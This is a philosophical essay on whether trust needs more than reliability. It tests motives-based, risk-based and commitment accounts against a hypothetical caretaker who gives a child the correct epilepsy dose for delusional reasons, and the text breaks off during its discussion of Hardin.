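# Motives-based accounts of trust and the reliable but deluded caretaker

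## The deluded caretaker and the terms of the dispute

Trust is an attitude towards those we depend on, and most philosophers hold that it involves more than reliance. To rely on someone or something is to plan on them behaving in a certain way. A person can rely on a ladder, an alarm clock or a neighbour's habits, but if a friend or doctor she trusts fails her, she may feel betrayed, which would be a strange thing to feel about a ladder. Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. According to motives-based accounts, an influential group of theories, to trust someone is to expect her to come through because she cares, is decent, or has some other motive of the right sort. These accounts offer a simple explanation of how someone can be perfectly reliable and still not deserve trust, which is that she does the right thing from the wrong motive.

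A caretaker who does her job faultlessly because of a delusion is a good test of that explanation. She and the three versions of her story below are hypothetical.

### The caretaker

A widower works long shifts and leaves his seven-year-old daughter with a live-in caretaker. The girl has epilepsy and needs three millilitres of liquid medicine at eight in the morning and eight in the evening. A late or wrong dose could bring on a seizure. In two years the caretaker has not missed a dose or got one wrong, and the girl eats properly and gets to school on time. Then the father finds out why the caretaker does all this, and he stops trusting her, although he cannot point to anything she has done badly.

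In version A, the caretaker believes the girl is a prophet reborn. She follows the doctor's sheet exactly because the prophet has to grow up healthy. She otherwise has no feeling for the girl, and without the belief she would have left after a month.

In version B, the caretaker loves the girl and would look after her whatever else she believed. Her delusion is about the routine. She believes that every morning her dead brother dictates the day's doses and times, and she follows his instructions without ever looking at the doctor's sheet. The instructions have never varied, and they match the sheet exactly.

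In Version C, the caretaker loves the girl and is not deluded. She took the dose from the label on the bottle. The doctor had written a three, but the pharmacist printed a five. The ink had smudged, and the caretaker read the five as a three. The two mistakes cancelled out, and she has given the prescribed three millilitres ever since.

In every version, the father knows the caretaker's record and has good grounds for expecting it to continue. The doctor does not plan to change the prescription. In versions A and B, a psychiatrist who has known the caretaker for years correctly tells the father that her belief is stable and has never led her to harm anyone. A real delusion may well be less steady, but these assumptions hold the care fixed, so that any change in the father's attitude must come from what he has learned about the source of the care.

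The false belief plays a different role in each version, which the distinction in philosophy of action between motivating and normative reasons helps to explain. A motivating reason is the consideration someone acts on, whether or not it is true. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. (*Justifiability and AI*, a paper on when the decisions of algorithms are justifiable, also builds its argument on this distinction.) When a caretaker measures out three millilitres at eight o'clock, the normative reason for doing so is that this dose prevents seizures. For an ordinary good caretaker, that fact is also the motivating reason. In version A, the caretaker's motivating reason is that the prophet must stay healthy, which is false because there is no prophet.

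In Version B, the caretaker looks after the girl for the sake of the girl's welfare, which is as good a reason as there could be. She gives three millilitres at eight o'clock because she believes her brother told her to, but he told her nothing. The caretaker with the misread label is in much the same position, since she has a good reason for looking after the girl and a false one for the dose.

In both B and C, a false belief happens to lead to the right dose, but the father probably would not react to them in the same way. If he learned about the misread label, he would correct the mistake and perhaps pay for an eye test. It is hard to imagine him deciding that he could no longer trust the caretaker with his daughter. An explanation of his reaction to the dead brother therefore must not imply that he would also stop trusting the caretaker who misread the label. It can't rest only on the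 fact that a false belief happens to lead to the right dose, because that is true in both cases.

### Reliance and trust

The father relied on the caretaker before his discovery, and he could go on relying on her afterwards, though he has lost whatever trust adds to reliance. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, holds that to rely on something happening, one need only plan on it happening and work around the supposition that it will. One can do that while having doubts, or without any view of the other person's character. The father can keep his shifts and count on the eight o'clock dose much as he would count on a timer.

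Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, the source of much of the later discussion, begins with everyday cases of leaving things in other people's care. Baier cannot guard her stamp collection all day or take her rubber tree on her travels, so she often has to leave such things with others, presumably people she trusts. She distinguishes trust from reliance by how people can respond when things go wrong. Someone who trusted can feel betrayed, or at least let down, while someone who merely relied has grounds only for disappointment. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used them as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, the neighbours might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had merely relied on his habits and he owed them no punctuality.

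One can also merely rely on a person who has a job to do. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) imagines a slapdash tax advisor whose boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows about the audits has good reason to rely on the advisor but no reason to trust him.

In ABC's radio interview *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Sam Baron, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, gives an example closer to the caretaker's case. He contrasts relying on a ladder, which people simply use without thinking too hard, with trusting a friend to look after a cat. The cat's owner may also expect the friend to feel a moral obligation to do it, and if he feels none, she might worry that he won't take the job seriously. (Baron is discussing AI systems that nobody can explain, and Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025) defends him against Ning Fan's objection that their opacity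 rules out trust.) Here the friend's motive matters at least partly as a predictor, because his sense of obligation keeps him doing the job. The caretaker's motive doesn't have that role, because the father already has good grounds for expecting the care to continue. If her motive still matters to him, it must be for some other reason.

Baier's test concerns failures, and the caretaker has not failed, but trust can also end without a failure. In *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*, Kelsall (2022) describes John, who tells a secret to Charlie, whom he takes for a close friend. Charlie does not like John, but he keeps the secret to curry favour with him because John is wealthy and well connected. Kelsall argues that if John found this out, he would be deeply hurt and reluctant to trust Charlie again, even though Charlie has kept the secret.

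The caretaker who thinks she is raising a prophet resembles Charlie, except that she is not deceitful. The caretaker who takes dictation from her brother is not much like Charlie. The father correctly believed that she loved his daughter. His discovery is more likely to frighten him than to hurt him, which suggests that he and John have lost different things.

Trust also has a definite scope. It is usually analyzed as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another to do a particular thing. The father might trust the caretaker with his daughter's medicine but not with his savings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions for trust within such a scope. The trustor (the one who trusts) must be open to betrayal, rely on the trustee (the one trusted) to be competent, and rely on her to be willing. Because trust requires being open to betrayal, it is in tension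 with checking up on people. Past a certain point, the more the father monitors the caretaker, the less he trusts her. If he reacts to his discovery by measuring what is left in the bottle every night, he has stopped trusting her with the medicine, even if he keeps her on.

Competence and willingness matter here because each delusion bears on a different one. In version A, the caretaker is willing to do the work at all because she believes in the prophet. In version B, nothing is wrong with her willingness, so any fault lies in her competence or something close to it. She is competent by stipulation if competence is the ability to dependably provide the right care, but not if it also requires knowing why the care is right, or at least taking instructions from someone who knows. The case of the dead brother is awkward for philosophers partly because they have argued far more about willingness,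 particularly the motive behind it, than about competence.

### Three families of theory

The philosopher Karen Jones coined the term "risk-assessment views" for theories on which people trust whenever they judge the risk of relying on someone to be low. On these views, the trustee is trustworthy if she is willing to do what others trust her to do, for whatever reason. The standard objection, which Jones also makes, is that these views cannot distinguish trust from reliance. On a risk-assessment account of the caretaker case, either the father's discovery has alerted him to a danger hidden by the caretaker's perfect record, or he is making a mistake.

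Katherine Hawley, whose own theory is of a different kind, supplied the label "motives-based" for accounts on which it matters what kind of motive the trustee has, not just whether she has one or how strong it is. Defenders of these accounts disagree about which motive it is. For Russell Hardin it is the trustee's own interest in maintaining the relationship, which leads her to count the trustor's interests among hers. For others it is moral integrity or a sense of obligation. For Baier it is goodwill, which Kelsall explains as caring about someone's interests because they are that person's interests. The goodwill may be directed at the trustor or at whatever the trustor has entrusted, in this case the girl.

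Motives-based accounts draw much of their support from examples like Charlie's. In another of Kelsall's examples, Renfield serves Count Dracula out of fear and a desire for immortality, motives so strong that nothing could defeat them. Van Helsing stands by his friends out of real attachment, but in some very unlikely circumstances someone could persuade him to abandon them. Renfield is more reliable, yet it sounds wrong to call him more trustworthy. Kelsall calls the thought behind such judgements the motivation intuition. He does not accept the usual conclusion from it, because he thinks the relationship between the two people, such as friendship, determines whether any particular motive is necessary.

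On the goodwill account, it is easy to say what is missing in version A. Baier, quoted in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025), distinguishes trust from reliance on people's dependable habits, on their fear or anger, and on "motives not directed to one at all". The caretaker is devoted to a prophet, and her devotion extends to the girl only because she is mistaken about who the girl is. Without that mistake she would have left within a month, so she hardly seems to care about the girl for the girl's own sake, even if one could say that she cares about this very child under a false description. The father can reasonably conclude that he was wrong about her. On the same account, it is much harder to say what is missing in the caretaker who loves the girl and listens to her brother.

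The third family of theories separates trust from reliance without appealing to any special motive. The best known is Hawley's, which holds that trust requires a commitment from the trustee. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains this with one of her examples. A colleague reliably brings too much lunch to work, and others may come to rely on the surplus. But the colleague has made no commitment to feed them, so it would be odd to speak of trust. For Hawley, a trustworthy person intends to keep her commitments, is able to keep them, and avoids taking on those she cannot keep. Her reasons for keeping them do not matter. The caretaker accepted the job and has done what she undertook to do. If this counts against the father's reaction, then even the caretaker who believes in the prophet is trustworthy on this account. Hawley could question whether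 someone who takes medical instructions from the dead has the competence her commitment requires, but that again raises the question of what competence is.

Pritchard discusses another case similar to the caretaker's, which he takes from Jennifer Lackey. A schoolteacher who is secretly a creationist teaches evolution because her job requires it, and she teaches it very well. Her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them, but Pritchard thinks that a pupil who learned what she believed would feel betrayed, because she was only asserting what she had to. She need not bear her pupils any ill will. Pritchard thinks she is disqualified because she does not believe what she teaches. That explanation does not apply to the caretaker in version B either, because she believes in the routine wholeheartedly. Charlie's motives were selfish, Renfield acts from fear and ambition, and the teacher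 is insincere, whereas the caretaker loves the child and sincerely does what she thinks is best for her.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty comes out most sharply as a set of claims about version B, each of which looks plausible taken alone.

1. The caretaker is reliable, and the father knows it.
2. She has a good motive.
3. Reliability together with a good motive is enough for trust.
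4. The father, who knows all this, reasonably distrusts her.

"Enough for trust" here means enough to make the caretaker trustworthy in the matter at hand. If she is reliable, has a good motive and needs nothing more, then she is trustworthy with the girl's medicine, and the father has all the evidence he needs to see this. Distrust is a negative attitude towards someone as a candidate for trust, which is more than merely not trusting her. The argument also assumes that it is unreasonable to distrust someone in a matter where one knows her to be trustworthy, which is hard to deny. The father therefore has no grounds for distrust, and at least one of the four claims is false. The other two versions are less puzzling, because it is doubtful that the caretaker has a good motive in version A and that the father would be reasonable to distrust her in version C.

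Someone who thinks that trust is a judgement of risk will most naturally deny that the caretaker is reliable in the way that matters. Pritchard calls an outcome safe when it could not easily fail to occur, and he argues that a high rate of success does not guarantee safety. The caretaker's routine matches the doctor's sheet, but nothing ensures that it will keep matching. If the doctor changed the dose tomorrow, the brother's dictation might stay the same. The caretaker who misread the label would also miss the change until someone told her, but then she would presumably listen. The case leaves open whether the deluded caretaker would take the father's word over her brother's, and this may be a large part of what worries the father. If she would, and the care really is secure, the risk theorist has to say instead that the father's distrust is unreasonable.

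Those who hold a motives-based account can explain version A by denying that the caretaker has a good motive. To explain version B the same way, they would have to argue that love is not really her motive for measuring out the dose. This is hard to argue, because love is why she wants to give the right dose, and the brother only tells her which dose that is. Otherwise they must admit that a good motive and reliability are not enough for trust, and say what else it requires.

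Hawley and those who follow her already deny that reliability and a good motive are enough for trust. Jones similarly observed in her early work that people can expect someone to be reliably benevolent towards them without trusting that person. On a commitment account, the missing element is the commitment. That alone does not explain the father's reaction, since the caretaker committed herself when she took the job.

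Another way to deny that reliability and a good motive are enough is to require that the trustee have good reasons for what she does, including the three-millilitre dose and the eight o'clock timing. This condition counts against the caretaker who listens to her brother, as the father's reaction requires. It also counts against the caretaker who misread the label, so its defenders must either accept that result or explain why a delusion is a worse basis for action than an ordinary error.

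The remaining option is to deny that the father reasonably distrusts the caretaker. Perhaps he has only stopped trusting her. According to D'Cruz (2020), distrust may rest on doubts about a person's quality of will, integrity or competence, and the father has no reason to doubt this caretaker's will or integrity. But the other three claims imply that he knows trust in her would be well placed, so this option requires showing that a person can reasonably withhold trust from someone who deserves it.

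## The view that reliability is enough

The easiest way to resolve the puzzle about version B is to hold that the caretaker's motive never mattered. On a risk-assessment account, her delusion matters only as evidence of how likely she is to keep giving the right dose.

### Trust as a bet

The social scientist Diego Gambetta gave the best-known version of this view in 1988. Cohen and Dienhart quote his definition, which says that calling someone trustworthy implies she is likely enough to do something that benefits us, or at least does us no harm. The definition does not mention her reasons for doing it. They also discuss a 1995 definition from management research, which Mayer and colleagues present as an extension of Gambetta's. It defines trust as accepting vulnerability because one expects the other party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor them. A later review found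 broad agreement on that definition, so philosophers who insist that trust involves a special motive disagree with much of the social science on trust.

The sociologist James Coleman treated trust as a choice under risk. Suppose the trustee will come through with probability p, and the trustor gains G if they do and loses L if they don't. On average, the trustor gains by trusting if pG is greater than (1 − p)L. As *Demoralising Trust* points out, someone might therefore take the risk because success is likely, or because the potential gain is large enough to make up for poor odds.

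Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, credit the betting view with explaining why trust is harder to justify when more is at stake. They imagine a woman organizing a protest group under a repressive government, who will go to prison if a recruit informs on her. She might sensibly recruit the relatives of existing members because they have more to lose by defecting, even if she doesn't think they are nobler than anyone else. The father also has a lot at stake, so even a small rise in the chance of a wrong dose could turn a good bet into a bad one.

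Another of their observations fits the betting view less well. A client who hires a dredging company can rely on its reputation, or she can study its methods, monitor the work and take out insurance. The more of these precautions she takes, the less she needs to trust the company. Nickel and Vaesen conclude that reasons for trusting differ from reasons for taking a risk, and that to some extent they exclude each other. A defender of the betting view can reply that insurance and monitoring reduce the client's stake, so she has less to bet. But studying the company's methods doesn't change her stake. It only gives her a better idea of the odds. If trust were simply a favourable estimate of the odds, a client whose research came out well should trust the company more.

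Philip Pettit's 1995 article *The Cunning of Trust* adds that trusting someone can make her more likely to prove reliable. *Demoralising Trust* classes it with Gambetta's as a risk-assessment account, although Pettit asks for more than a favourable estimate. In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004), Pettit says that to trust someone in the full sense is to rely on her openly, expecting that this will give her more reason and more motive to prove reliable. She may respond because she is trustworthy, or because she wants to be well thought of and would lose the trustor's good opinion by failing. Trust is cunning because of this second motive, which can lead someone who is merely vain to behave well.

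Unlike Gambetta's account, Pettit's can identify a mistake the father might make in version A. The caretaker who believes in the prophet would give the medicine on time whether or not the father counted on her, and his good opinion probably means little to her. If he thought his reliance on her helped motivate her, he was wrong, and he could learn this without thinking her any less reliable. The implications of Pettit's account are less clear for the caretaker who takes dictation from her brother. She may care a great deal about what the father thinks of her, but his trust would not change where she gets the dose.

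### Nickel's argument against restricting trust

Gambetta's and Coleman's accounts of trust do not specify why people rely on each other. Many philosophers object that this makes the concept of trust too broad. Nickel (2017), in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, responds by asking what these philosophers gain by narrowing it.

Nickel begins with a game that economists use to study trust. Francesca can give George $20, which George can turn into $80, but he need not give any back. She thinks George regards her as an enemy and likes to keep his enemies close, so she hands over the money, expecting that he will probably return some. In explanations of how cooperation arises, Francesca's willingness to pay counts as trust whatever her reasons. Most philosophers would say she does not really trust George, since she expects neither goodwill nor integrity from him. Nickel calls such views restrictive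 because they limit the reasons and motives compatible with trust.

Following a suggestion of Russell Hardin's, Nickel proposes that a theory of trust should explain both how trust arises from people's needs and interests and how it gives rise to cooperative practices and institutions. If trust did neither, it would be hard to see why it matters so much in social philosophy. Nickel then considers how cooperation starts between parties who share no history and hardly any customs. He quotes a nineteenth-century account in which the French explorer La Salle lands with an armed party in the middle of an Illinois settlement. Both sides are ready to fight. Then two chiefs come forward with a calumet, a ceremonial pipe that signals peace, La Salle holds up another, and before long the Illinois are feeding their visitors by hand.

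An unrestrictive theory counts this as trust and can use it to explain any regular dealings that follow. Nickel thinks a restrictive theory faces a dilemma. Its defenders may deny that La Salle and the Illinois trusted each other, in which case trust did not help to start their cooperation. The process seems to work the same way whether or not the parties are optimistic about each other's goodwill, so the restriction draws a distinction that does not matter to the explanation. Alternatively, its defenders may insist that each side believed in the other's goodwill. But the account does not describe their attitudes that way, and one raised pipe would have been weak evidence for such a belief.

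Philosophers usually defend the restrictions by appealing to a felt difference between trust and mere reliance. Nickel replies that this begs the question, and that some languages distinguish the two less sharply than English does. The Dutch word *betrouwbaarheid*, for example, can translate both "reliability" and "trustworthiness".

Nickel does not regard the argument as decisive, because trust is a contested public concept, like democracy, and social scientists have no authority to settle its boundaries for everyone else. He recommends treating explanatory power as one way to grade theories, and his preferred theory is itself mildly restrictive. On that theory, to trust someone is to hold her to an expectation about how she will act, but she does not have to act because of that expectation. The father could trust all three caretakers in this sense.

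The argument is strongest where people have no evidence about each other, but the father has two years of it. Nickel himself discusses a distinction that some psychologists and sociologists draw between confidence, which rests on experience of how someone behaves, and trust, which is needed when such experience is lacking. In these terms, the father mostly had confidence in the caretaker's handling of the medicine. His case is about how cooperation ends, and here the caretaker's motive may well make a practical difference. If many parents would dismiss a caretaker on discovering something like this, then a theory that ignores what people think of each other's motives will fail to predict when they stop cooperating. Unrestrictive theorists can accept this, since they allow people to trust for any reason, including beliefs about motives. But they can't accept that the father might keep the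 caretaker on, willingly and without extra checks, and still have stopped trusting her. If he is as willing to rely on her as before, then on Coleman's account he still trusts her, however uneasy he feels.

### Why a clean record may prove little

Someone who takes the risk view doesn't have to call the father's reaction a mistake. He may suspect that the care will not last, and a perfect record is little evidence against this. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that care that depends on a delusion has a 1% chance of failing in any month, that ordinary good care has a 0.1% chance, and that the months are independent.

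| Invented example | Care that depends on a delusion | Ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in one month | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one failure in the next 24 months | 21% | 2.4% |
| Chance of a clean record over 24 months | 79% | 98% |
| Chance of a clean record over 33 months | 72% | 97% |

The two caretakers carry very different risks, but either would probably have a clean record after two years. If the father initially thought he was equally likely to have hired either one, 24 clean months would lower the probability that he had hired the riskier one only from 50% to about 45%. Another nine clean months would lower it to about 43%. It would take around twenty clean years to fall to 10%, and his daughter would have grown up by then.

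He learns far more from discovering the cause of the care. Suppose he originally thought that one caretaker in a hundred was of the riskier kind. Given her clean record, he would put the chance of a failure over the next two years at about 2.5%. After his discovery he would put it at 21%, although her record hasn't changed. By Coleman's rule, relying on her used to be a good bet as long as the loss from a failure would be less than about 39 times his gain from good care. Now the loss would have to be less than about four times the gain. Many parents would refuse that bet when a wrong dose could cause a seizure.

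The risk view also explains well why the father would treat the misread label differently. The mistake is dangerous until he discovers it, perhaps more dangerous than the delusion, since the caretaker could read the next label correctly and give five millilitres. But once he has shown her the doctor's sheet, the danger is over. If he shows the sheet to the caretaker who listens to her brother, she may agree that it matches what her brother told her and go on following his instructions. On this view, the father is frightened by an error he can't correct. This explains the difference between versions B and C without mentioning motives or the quality of anyone's reasons, which is a serious challenge to rival theories.

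### What delusions are like

Whether the suspicion is sound depends on how stable delusions are. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. This suggests some stability, but the definition concerns resistance to argument, and conviction can still rise and fall over time. Antipsychotic medication also often weakens it.

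Recovery would affect the first two caretakers differently. If the caretaker in version A stopped believing in the prophet, she would lose her only reason for staying, so the father would have reason to fear her recovery. If the caretaker in version B stopped hearing from her brother, she would still love the girl and would presumably read the doctor's sheet. The only dangerous period would be the transition, when she might not know whom to believe.

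A delusion can also persist without much influence on what someone does. In the early twentieth century, the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler described patients who believed they were kings or popes but still did manual work on the ward. People with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often make no effort to find the missing person, though a few have attacked the supposed impostor. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that delusions are not really beliefs. Lisa Bortolotti disagrees in her 2009 book *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs*. She argues that people with ordinary beliefs also ignore evidence, contradict themselves and fail to act on what they profess, so delusions differ from other irrational beliefs in degree.

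Patients often act on their delusions. In a 1993 study of 83 newly admitted patients with delusions, the psychiatrist Simon Wessely and colleagues found that at least half had acted on one, though violence was uncommon. A hospital sample probably overstates the proportion, because people often reach hospital as a result of something they have done. The father's caretakers, however, have acted on their delusions twice a day for two years, and the worry for him is that they might stop.

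Nor does a delusion in one area have to spread to others. The DSM-5 recognizes a condition called delusional disorder, in which a person's functioning is not markedly impaired apart from the effects of the delusion, and her behaviour is not obviously bizarre. The psychiatrist's reassurance in the caretaker story is therefore not far-fetched. In schizophrenia, by contrast, delusions commonly occur along with hallucinations or disorganized thinking, which could disrupt a medicine routine in their own right. A father who knew only that his caretaker had some delusion or other would have reason to find out more, and what he found out might reassure him. (The unfair distrust that people with delusions often meet is a separate matter.)

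None of this gives a monthly failure rate for someone like the caretaker, and the 1% in the example could be far too high. Still, the father's suspicion would be reasonable at first. It is harder to say what he should think after the psychiatrist has answered it.

### If the delusion were permanent and harmless

In the original case, the psychiatrist vouches for the caretaker, but some risks remain, such as a change of prescription. To remove those risks, suppose that the caretaker will have her delusion for life and that it will never lead her to harm anyone. Whenever the doctor changes the dose, her brother's dictation happens to change with it. In an emergency she does what any sensible adult would do. She is exactly as likely to fail as an ordinary good caretaker, and the father knows all of this.

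Risk cannot justify the father in distrusting the caretaker, or even in withholding trust from her, because the risk is now the same in both cases. A risk theorist has to conclude that his remaining unease is a mistake, like a nervous passenger's fear of a plane that she knows to be safe. The theorist can also explain the mistake. In everyday life, people who act on bizarre beliefs are harder to predict, so it makes sense to be wary of them, and that habit persists even when a thought experiment stipulates that the risk is equal.

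The explanation is plausible, but the risk theorist must then say the same about John, whose supposed friend Charlie kept his secret only to curry favour with him. John too would be making a mistake if he stopped trusting Charlie while knowing that the secret was safe. The risk theorist could reply that John has lost a friend and is calling that a loss of trust. This reply works fairly well for the father in version A, where he has lost someone who he thought cared about his daughter. In version B he has lost no such person, so if his unease is reasonable there, it must have another source.

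A more radical reply is that readers do not really accept the stipulations. They may agree that the dictation will always match the prescription and yet, guided by experience, still picture a woman who might give the wrong dose tomorrow. Psychologists have found something similar in moral judgement. In a well-known thought experiment, a brother and sister have sex once, in secret and using contraception, and the story makes clear that no harm results. Many people condemn them and then struggle to say why. In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many participants did not believe that the act was harmless. Much of the seemingly unreasoned condemnation may therefore have been ordinary judgement about danger.

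The same could easily be true of the caretaker. The stipulated version is much stranger than the original, since nothing explains why an imaginary brother's instructions should keep matching a real doctor's prescriptions. A lifelong coincidence is hard to believe, and a reader who tacitly assumes it will end is again imagining a case in which the father is right to worry. Adding a mechanism that keeps the instructions accurate would create a different problem. If, for example, the caretaker half notices the doctor's sheet each morning and then imagines instructions to match, she is following the sheet after all, and the father has less reason to be uneasy.

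But doubts about stipulations can't explain away every counterexample to the risk view. Renfield, who serves Dracula out of fear and ambition, is supposed to be more reliable than Van Helsing but less trustworthy. Doubts about Renfield's reliability would explain this judgment only if they were so strong that readers thought him less reliable than Van Helsing. One could give the father a similar choice between the deluded caretaker, whose chance of failing is 0.1% a month, and a loving but forgetful one, whose chance is 0.3%. If he trusts the forgetful one more and confirms that he believes the figures, a hidden estimate of risk is a poor explanation of his preference. A defender of the risk view could reply that he is thinking of situations the figures don't cover, but would need to say which ones. Otherwise, no preference of the father's could count against the view.

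### Experiments on betrayal and calculation

It is uncertain what readers of a thought experiment are assuming. Laboratory games offer more control because the experimenter can fix the payoffs and, in some designs, also take account of the probabilities.

In 2004 the economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser reported an experiment that compared betting on a person with betting on chance. The first player could take a safe option that paid both players 10, or a risky one that paid either 15 to each player or 8 to her and 22 to the second player. In the trust game, the second player chose between the two risky outcomes. In a matching game, chance decided, though the second player still received the money. Each first player named the lowest probability of getting 15 each at which she would take the risk, and the gamble went ahead only if the real probability was at least that high. In the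 trust game, the real probability was the share of second players who chose that outcome. In the matching game, the experimenters had fixed it beforehand.

A first player who cared only about her average winnings would ask for a probability of about 0.29. On average, first players asked for 0.32 when chance decided and 0.54 when a person decided. Expecting strangers to be selfish would not explain the gap, because the players named the odds they would accept and did not have to guess the actual odds. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that people dislike being betrayed as well as losing the money, and called this betrayal aversion. With colleagues, they later found the same pattern in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman.

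This result is hard to explain if people decide whether to trust by weighing risk alone, since the players treated the same odds and payoffs differently depending on whether a person was involved. A defender of the risk account can reasonably reply that the players were still calculating but counted the pain of betrayal as a loss. But the defender then concedes that people expect something of each other that they do not expect of chance.

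A 2012 study by the psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning found the opposite. They compared a trust game with a lottery, telling participants the odds of winning. When the odds were poor, participants were more willing to risk their money on a person than on the lottery. Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggested that people feel they ought to treat a stranger as if he were decent. Their method differed from the original, so this is not a straightforward failure to replicate, but betrayal aversion evidently depends on how the experimenter asks the question. The original method is also demanding for participants. As Krueger, Grüning and Aizenberg emphasize, the probability that another person will reciprocate is normally unknown, which makes trust a decision under uncertainty rather than risk. Some of Bohnet and Zeckhauser's players may have asked for better odds because they disliked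 an unknown probability, even though the design was supposed to make it irrelevant.

Jillian Jordan and colleagues came closer to studying motives in a 2016 paper, *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. Participants could help someone else at a cost to themselves, and they could find out the exact cost before deciding. Other participants then entrusted more money to helpers who had not looked at the cost than to those who had. A second experiment, which measured calculation by how long helpers spent considering the cost, had similar results. In both experiments, participants were more likely to help without calculating when they knew that others would see how they had decided.

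The helpers who had not calculated were also more trustworthy, in that they returned more of the money entrusted to them. Those who trusted them more may therefore have been making a sensible prediction, as Gambetta would recommend, so their trust does not establish that people care about how someone comes to do the right thing as well as whether she does it. The experiments support the father's first suspicion, that the source of good conduct is evidence about how long it will last, but they do not show whether the source matters once that evidence has been taken into account.

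The betrayal experiments hold the odds fixed but vary the source of a bad outcome. A second player who shares the money out of kindness counts the same as one who does it to feel superior, and first players never find out which they have met. The father's question is about the source of a good outcome. His caretaker has given him everything he hoped for, and if she did fail him, it would probably not be because she had decided to put her own interests first. In an experiment closer to his situation, researchers would present two people who return the money equally often for different reasons, check that participants believe the rates, and ask which person they would rather depend on.

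## The view that trust depends on the trustee's motives

Motives-based accounts predict that, in such an experiment, people will prefer to depend on someone who returns the money because she cares about the other player rather than someone who returns it just as often to look generous. Philosophers who hold these accounts disagree about which motives count. Their disagreement matters a good deal in version A, where the caretaker serves a prophet, but hardly at all in version B, where she loves the girl.

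Versions B and C together raise a problem for all of these philosophers. The caretaker has the same motive whether she takes the dose from her brother or from a misread label, so her motive can't explain why the father would stop trusting her in one case and only correct her in the other. A motives-based explanation of version B has to draw on something else, most obviously competence, which most of these accounts also require.

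### Goodwill as a condition of trust

Baier models trust on entrusting. The trustor leaves the trustee some discretion over how to look after something she values, which gives him the chance to harm it. The trustor accepts this risk because she expects goodwill, or at least has no reason to expect ill will or indifference. Goodwill need not be the trustee's only motive. Customers can rely on a shopkeeper to guard against poisoned food because he cares about his profits, and also trust him to want them unharmed. Baier could therefore accept that the father trusts a caretaker who works partly for her wages. The caretaker who believes in the prophet is different because she has no goodwill towards the girl.

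Baier does not always require much of the trustee's motives, though. She describes a child who feels less loved than she would like but still has good reason to trust her parents with her health and success, because they care about these things, perhaps out of pride or a wish to carry on the family name. The caretaker in version A cares about the girl's health at least as much as such parents do. If family pride is a good enough motive, it isn't obvious why reverence for a prophet is not. One difference is that the proud parents are right about who their child is.

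Karen Jones developed the goodwill account in a 1996 paper, *Trust as an Affective Attitude*. Cogley's *Trust and the Trickster Problem* (2012) quotes her definition of trust as optimism that another person's goodwill and competence will extend to the matter in which we depend on that person. The trustor also expects the trusted person to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her". That thought need not outweigh every other consideration, but someone who expected it to be outweighed every time would not be trusting.

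The expectation about being counted on helps Jones explain why trust can be unwelcome. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who resent someone's trust mind his counting on them, not his thinking well of them. The expectation also makes Jones's verdict on version A firmer than Baier's, because the caretaker there has no goodwill towards the girl and is also unmoved by the thought that the girl and her father are counting on her. In version B she loves the girl and presumably wants very much not to let her down.

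Jones thinks that trust is more like hope than prediction, and that it shapes how people interpret evidence. Because Othello trusts Iago, he misses signs of danger that others would notice. Jones's view could explain why the father might still be uneasy after the psychiatrist has reassured him. While he trusted the caretaker, he saw her punctuality as devotion to his daughter. He now sees the same two years differently, and learning the failure rates won't make him see them as he did before.

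That explains why the unease lasts but does not justify it. Cogley also doubts that the optimism has to be an emotion, because beliefs can bias people in the same way. For example, people who find a man likeable tend to credit him with other good qualities.

Cogley's own account begins with confidence tricksters such as Bernie Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud. Madoff might tell a good-hearted investor that a deal will fall through without her money. He expects her to respond kindly to the thought that he is counting on her, much as Jones's definition requires, yet he does not trust her. If she turned him down, he might be disappointed, but he could not reasonably feel betrayed. Cogley concludes that someone who trusts must also believe that the other person owes him goodwill because of their relationship. Friends, partners and parents owe such goodwill. A drycleaner normally doesn't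 owe it to a customer, though after years of friendly talk the customer might think otherwise.

A live-in caretaker who has looked after a widower's daughter for two years is surely closer to a friend than to a drycleaner. If so, Cogley can explain why the father might feel wronged in version A even though the caretaker never missed a dose. The father thought she owed his daughter some real concern, and she had none. In version B, she gives the girl all the goodwill she owes her.

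Cogley also separates trusting from entrusting, which helps with a case that Coleman's betting view could not accommodate. He imagines Elizabeth Edwards deciding whether to check up on her husband, the politician John Edwards, after his affair came out. She might leave him alone because she believes he will be faithful. Or she might doubt this but still leave him alone, because she can't obsess about him and put on a brave face for their children. In that case she entrusts the marriage to him without trusting him. For Cogley, trust requires the belief that the other person will come through out of goodwill. The father in version A expects the doses to continue for a different reason, so he could willingly keep the caretaker on, without extra checks, and still not trust her.

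### Self-interest and moral integrity

Hardin grounds trustworthiness in the trustee's interest in keeping up the relationship, so on his account the caretaker who believes in the prophet is trustworthy. She wants above all to stay near the prophet, and she can stay only as long as the father is satisfied with her. She therefore has a strong interest in serving the father's interests. Like a risk theorist, Hardin would have to say that the father is making a mistake.

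The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Hardin's account with an example that partly resembles version A. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. Since they don't know about the daydreams, he can ignore their interest in not being seen as objects and look after enough of their other interests to make them stay. On Hardin's account he is trustworthy, but the women would disagree if they knew why he employed them.

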